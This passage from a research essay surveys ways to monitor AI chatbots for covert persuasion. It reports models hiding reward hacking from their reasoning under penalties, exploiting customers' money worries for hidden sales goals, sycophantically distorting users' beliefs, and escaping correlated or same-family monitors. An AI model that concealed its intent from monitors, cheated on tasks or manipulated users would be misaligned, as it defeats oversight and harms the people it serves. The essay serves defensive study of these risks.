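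*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results of the run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

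OpenAI reports in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and makes the model hide its intent. The same could happen with persuasion. If a developer penalised reasoning such as "this will make them feel guilty", the model might stop writing such sentences but continue to appeal to guilt. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and Google avoids training directly against its monitors.

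Penalties on the final reply may have a similar effect. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning in its final reply that it had cheated also removed mentions of the cheating from its reasoning. Training a chatbot to sound less manipulative might therefore make its reasoning less informative too.

### Can many conversations make up for the misses?

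A chatbot used by many people gives a monitor many chances to notice something. If the monitor catches a share *p* of affected conversations, and each catch is independent of the others, then after *n* such conversations

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the 16% detection rate for everyday choices, the chance of at least one flag across 20 affected conversations is 97%. At 5%, the rate with the instruction to focus on practical factors, it is 64%.

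These figures are too optimistic if the misses share a cause. Every conversation with a chatbot uses the same network, and usually the same standing instructions, so something that keeps an influence out of the text in one conversation may do so in all of them. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of affected conversations for one chatbot in five and none for the other four. It still catches 16% on average, but checking 20 affected conversations from a randomly chosen chatbot would give only a 20% chance of a flag, and checking 2,000 would not improve it.

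Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results contain real examples of this. On exam questions, the monitor caught 75% of the influenced answers from Grok 3 Mini but only 5% on average from the other six models. When five different monitors read the same reasoning about everyday choices, each caught between 4% and 23% of the influenced answers. If their misses had been independent, at least one of the five would have caught about 53%, but together they caught only 27%. Much of the reasoning probably contained no sign of the influence.

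Reading a model's written reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The reasoning may also have contained plausible excuses that led the monitor to overlook violations.

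False alarms limit the value of a single flag. On everyday choices, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.6% of answers when the prompt contained no remark, and 2.9% when it contained a remark that didn't change the answer. Again assuming independence, the monitor would raise at least one false alarm in 20 conversations 11% of the time if none contained a remark, and 45% of the time if each contained a remark that didn't change the answer.

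An overseer could compare how often different chatbots are flagged instead of reacting to each flag. Out of 10,000 conversations without any remark, the monitor would flag about 60. If a remark had changed the answer in 1,000 of them, it would flag about 214, and the increase would be easy to notice. But if a remark had changed only 100 answers, it would flag about 75 conversations, 16 of them correctly, and the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

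A real monitor would also have to look for many possible influences, because nobody would tell it which one mattered. If it checked for 50 influences, each with an independent 0.6% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of harmless conversations.

### What the written reasoning does reveal

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is much better at finding explicit plans than manipulation that needs no reasoning. OpenAI's models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on coding tasks, and a monitor can flag a statement like that. Korbak and colleagues describe similar statements about sabotage, and about transferring money because a website had told the model to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that models can rarely control their chains of thought when asked to.

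These strengths apply to the most worrying kind of manipulation. An agent that invents several identities to pressure someone has to track what each has claimed and decide what each should write next, which would be hard to do over many messages without written reasoning. Monitoring could also help a company catch customers who use its models for covert campaigns, since a chatbot told to promote one side will often mention the instruction in its reasoning.

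Developers may also be able to make implicit influences more visible. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to acknowledge when a cue, such as a professor's opinion, had affected their answers. They then rewarded the models for following new cues to wrong answers. Afterward, only 6% of the models' responses followed a cue without the reasoning revealing it, compared with 88% for models that had not been trained to acknowledge cues. An alternative method intended to remove the bias raised the figure to 99%.

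The method needs examples in which the developer knows what influenced the answer. To test for flattery, a developer could submit the same business plan twice, once as a proud owner and once as a sceptical investor, and see whether the model's assessment changed. The developer could then train the model to acknowledge when the owner's pride had affected its assessment.

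## What kinds of monitoring could catch a persuader that does not reason about persuading?

A persuader has to send messages to people, and a successful one changes what they believe or do. Monitoring could look for evidence in both the messages and these changes, even if the system's written reasoning reveals nothing and it planned nothing.

### Searching replies for manipulation

The cheapest approach is to have a program read each reply. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count manipulative cues and tested it against 5,401 annotations of 499 chatbot messages. They relied on it only in their public policy experiments, because they hadn't validated it on conversations about finance or health. The model also found cues more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, so a company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users could get a misleading rate of manipulative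 cues.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied what an outsider can detect from the conversation alone when a business gives its chatbot a hidden sales goal. They asked 15 models for advice on 540 everyday decisions, noted which option each model recommended, and then told it to promote the other one. One customer was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher from an airline, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the goal, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

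Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money worries in this way. The researchers trained small classifiers to distinguish such replies from ordinary sales talk. On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the best classifier was right 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% when it was also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

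Monitoring needs to take the customer's message into account because the same reply can exploit one person and be harmless to another. When the researchers replaced what the customer had disclosed with its opposite, 4,226 replies changed category. A classifier that saw only these replies could do no better than guessing, while one that also saw the messages was right 96% of the time.

The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. Jiang and colleagues found that AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one, fell from 84% to 73% (guessing would give 50%). The classifiers also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting replies mention the customer's situation too.

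It was even harder to tell whether a business had set a goal at all. A classifier trained on openly pushy replies had an AUROC of 95% on similar ones. This fell to 61% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal and sound neutral, and to 48% when it was instructed to give only plain facts. Two people who judged 50 of the neutral-sounding replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. For neutral-sounding replies from unfamiliar models, training on both open and hidden goals raised the AUROC from 53% to 84%.

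### Why fact-filled replies escape

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not flag a chatbot that argued only from its product's merits, because Jiang and colleagues count that as ordinary sales talk.

A monitor that flagged every persuasive technique would flag almost everything a chatbot writes. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five models answered questions taken from Reddit, without instructions to persuade anyone. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, most often an appeal to logic. Only 63% of popular human answers to the same posts contained one. A monitor that flagged only the unpleasant techniques would miss the long lists of facts that worked best in the political experiments.

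A monitor could count claims instead, since claim density predicted persuasion in those experiments. But a conversation about filling in a tax return may contain as many claims as one about immigration. Checking the claims for accuracy finds falsehoods, but it doesn't detect when accurate claims all support the same side.

One-sidedness is much easier to detect across many conversations than in one. Suppose that when discussing a new tram line, a fair chatbot picks supporting facts over opposing ones half the time, while a biased one picks them 55% of the time. In a conversation with 20 claims, the biased chatbot would make 11 supporting claims on average instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 1,000 conversations of that length, it would make about 11,000 instead of 10,000. If each claim were an independent choice, chance alone would rarely shift the total by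 more than about 140.

It is harder to decide what a fair balance would be. Giving equal numbers of facts for and against a vaccine's safety would mislead people. An overseer could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing a chatbot with its previous version, or with the same model without the business's instructions. The comparison would show whether the balance had changed, but not which version was fairer.

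### Probes and reward models

Other methods examine activity inside a network. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* applies probes to the internal activity of a small Llama model as it processes a conversation, which can be one that a different model took part in. The probes were trained on roughly 100 AI-written conversations of each kind. On a separate set of AI-written dialogues, they correctly classified whether persuasion had succeeded in 95% of whole conversations and 91% of single turns. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because persuasion succeeded in most of those conversations.

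The probes were less accurate on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. They did best around the middle of the conversation, where people usually announced their decision, and small talk after that led to errors. In one conversation where the persuasion failed, the probes' estimated chance of success rose when the speakers wished each other a nice day.

These probes could catch a shallow persuader because they respond to the listener's apparent agreement rather than to any plan to persuade. But they don't show whether the persuasion was fair, and people often change their minds without saying so. Their main advantage is speed, since a running model already produces the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than programs that read the text.

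Probes for deception are less suitable. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in familiar conditions, with an AUROC of 99.9% for the smallest model. The researchers also tested how fragile the probes were when models wrote in other styles, such as a pirate's. Even a robust probe might miss a chatbot that repeats a false statistic or picks only favourable true ones, because neither behaviour requires a deceptive strategy.

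When a reward model chooses the replies, an overseer can test the reward model directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test used 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, for example by asking it to make a moral decision for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked from them. Giving the reward model more replies to choose from did not much change how often it chose a harmful one.

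An overseer might have used the same test to learn which arguments the small British chatbot's reward model scored highest, without recruiting any listeners. But the test requires access to the reward model, which an operator can easily keep private.

### Measuring changes of belief

*Persuasion Index* (2026) predicts persuasion from features of the text, but finds that the effect of some kinds of language probably also depends on the medium and the audience's existing beliefs. The most general test is therefore to randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare their beliefs afterwards. This can detect any persuader that changes the beliefs being measured, whatever method it uses.

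The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. For a simple comparison of two groups,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers, and the shift is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real shift of that size at 80%. With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point shift takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800 people in each group.

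Researchers can reduce this number by also asking for people's opinions before the conversation. Most of the variation in later answers comes from differences between people that already existed, and adjusting for the earlier answers removes it. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number falls to (1 − *r*²) times the original.

| Average shift to detect | No adjustment | Adjusted, *r* = 0.8 | Adjusted, *r* = 0.9 |
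|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 per group | 140 | 75 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 | 1,900 |
| 0.4 points | 61,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 |

Each experiment by Akbulut and colleagues had about 370 people per group. On these assumptions, a trial of that size could reliably detect a shift of about 5 points without adjusting for people's earlier answers, so it could easily miss a slight bias in a popular chatbot. Adjustment also helps less in long trials, because earlier answers predict distant ones less well.

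Harm to a small minority is especially hard to detect. If a chatbot shifts the beliefs of 2% of its users by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, the average shift is only 0.4 points. A trial of the susceptible users alone would need about 25 people per group, but researchers would first have to identify them.

A trial also measures only the beliefs that researchers think to ask about. When it finds a shift, somebody still has to read the conversations to judge whether the persuasion was fair.

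### Following a belief through a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a tool that can show where in a conversation a belief changes. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after each of the AI's messages. The researchers analysed 255 rounds, each with a survey before and after a conversation with GPT-5.

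Of the 84 people whose answers the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then partly drifted back. Comparing only the first and last answers would miss the early peak, and the average would describe neither group well. An investigator can also use the ratings to find which message came just before a large shift and start reading there.

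The style of the messages did not predict their effect well. In a group of 32 people, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, and neither appeals to logic nor appeals to emotion had a clear association with it. An analysis of 750 earlier debates gave similar results.

People don't normally rate their beliefs after every message, so the method suits experiments better than live monitoring. The repeated questions might also change the result, for instance by making people keep their answers consistent.

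Simulated listeners would avoid these problems and cost much less, but they may not respond like people. Moore and colleagues had a language model score conversations from 0 to 100 for how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65. A simulated listener that kept an explicit network of related beliefs and adjusted them after each claim scored 81. The choice of simulated listener also changed which AI persuaders appeared best, so a company that relied on a poor simulation might release the wrong model.

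### Studying real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some of those they found, the chatbot agreed that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

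A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised the worrying ones. The researchers then grouped the summaries, so they could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

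Sycophantic agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs and outright fabrication was rare, so this method can catch sycophancy that a fact-checker would miss. User ratings would have been misleading, since people gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation.

The rates are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter when the harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated 0.1% of harmless conversations as severe, it would add about 1,500 false cases to the roughly 1,100 that the study reports for beliefs.

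Privacy rules also limited the study. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person's beliefs changed over months. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, they looked for trends in conversations that users had rated. Potential for distortion became more common in these rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed. The study also had no comparison group, and a slight political bias would probably look normal in each conversation on its own.

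### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Main requirement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that read replies | Seconds | Labelled examples | Pressure, and exploitation of what users disclose | Arguments made of facts, unfamiliar tactics |
| Claim checks across many conversations | Hours or days | Many conversations on one subject | Falsehoods and one-sided facts | Flattery, simple requests to act |
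| Probes for successful persuasion | Almost immediate | A network's activations | Conversations in which the user gives way | Silent changes of mind, and whether the persuasion was fair |
| Tests of the reward model | Hours | Access to the reward model | Selection that favours harmful replies | Systems whose operators hide the reward model |
| Randomised trials | Weeks | Thousands of people | Any shift in the beliefs measured | Other beliefs, harm to a few people |
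| Studies of real use | Days or weeks | Conversation logs | Flattery and dependence | Slight bias, effects outside the chat |

Randomised trials are the best of these methods for finding an unexpected kind of shallow persuader, because they require no theory of how it works. They are too slow and expensive to run on every change to a chatbot, but they can make the cheaper methods more useful. If a trial showed that a new version moved opinion on rent control by 2 points, the company could compare its replies with the old version's and train a classifier to recognise the difference. The company would have to repeat the trial from time to time, because further training could produce a tactic that the classifier didn't recognise.

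### When no company is watching

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run the model privately and the developer has no conversations to study. The developer can run a trial before release, and a university or government institute can test the model afterwards, but neither would have the private reward model that a campaign might use with it.

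The operator could apply every method in the table, but an operator that wants to mislead people has no reason to. Monitoring would then have to happen where people receive the messages. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a platform hosting many businesses' chatbots, a browser extension or a consumer regulator could run their classifiers, which need only the customer's message and the reply. A platform could also require businesses to register their chatbots' commercial goals, so nobody would have to infer them from the text. Probes like those in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* could also work from a transcript, since they use a separate model to read it.

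People can also monitor their own conversations. The prototype in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* shows a notice naming the kind of pressure in the chatbot's latest reply. Users can then see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the possible hidden incentive behind it. This doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but a tool that looks for pressure will probably miss a calm but selective list of facts. The people most attached to a flattering chatbot may also be the least likely to install the tool.

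A campaign that sends text messages is harder to monitor, because each recipient sees only one conversation and the companies that run encrypted services cannot read any of them. Researchers could ask recipients to donate their messages, then pool them to look for one-sided claims, but they would first need to know that the campaign existed. An opinion poll might show that opinions had shifted, but not whether a chatbot or the news had caused the shift.
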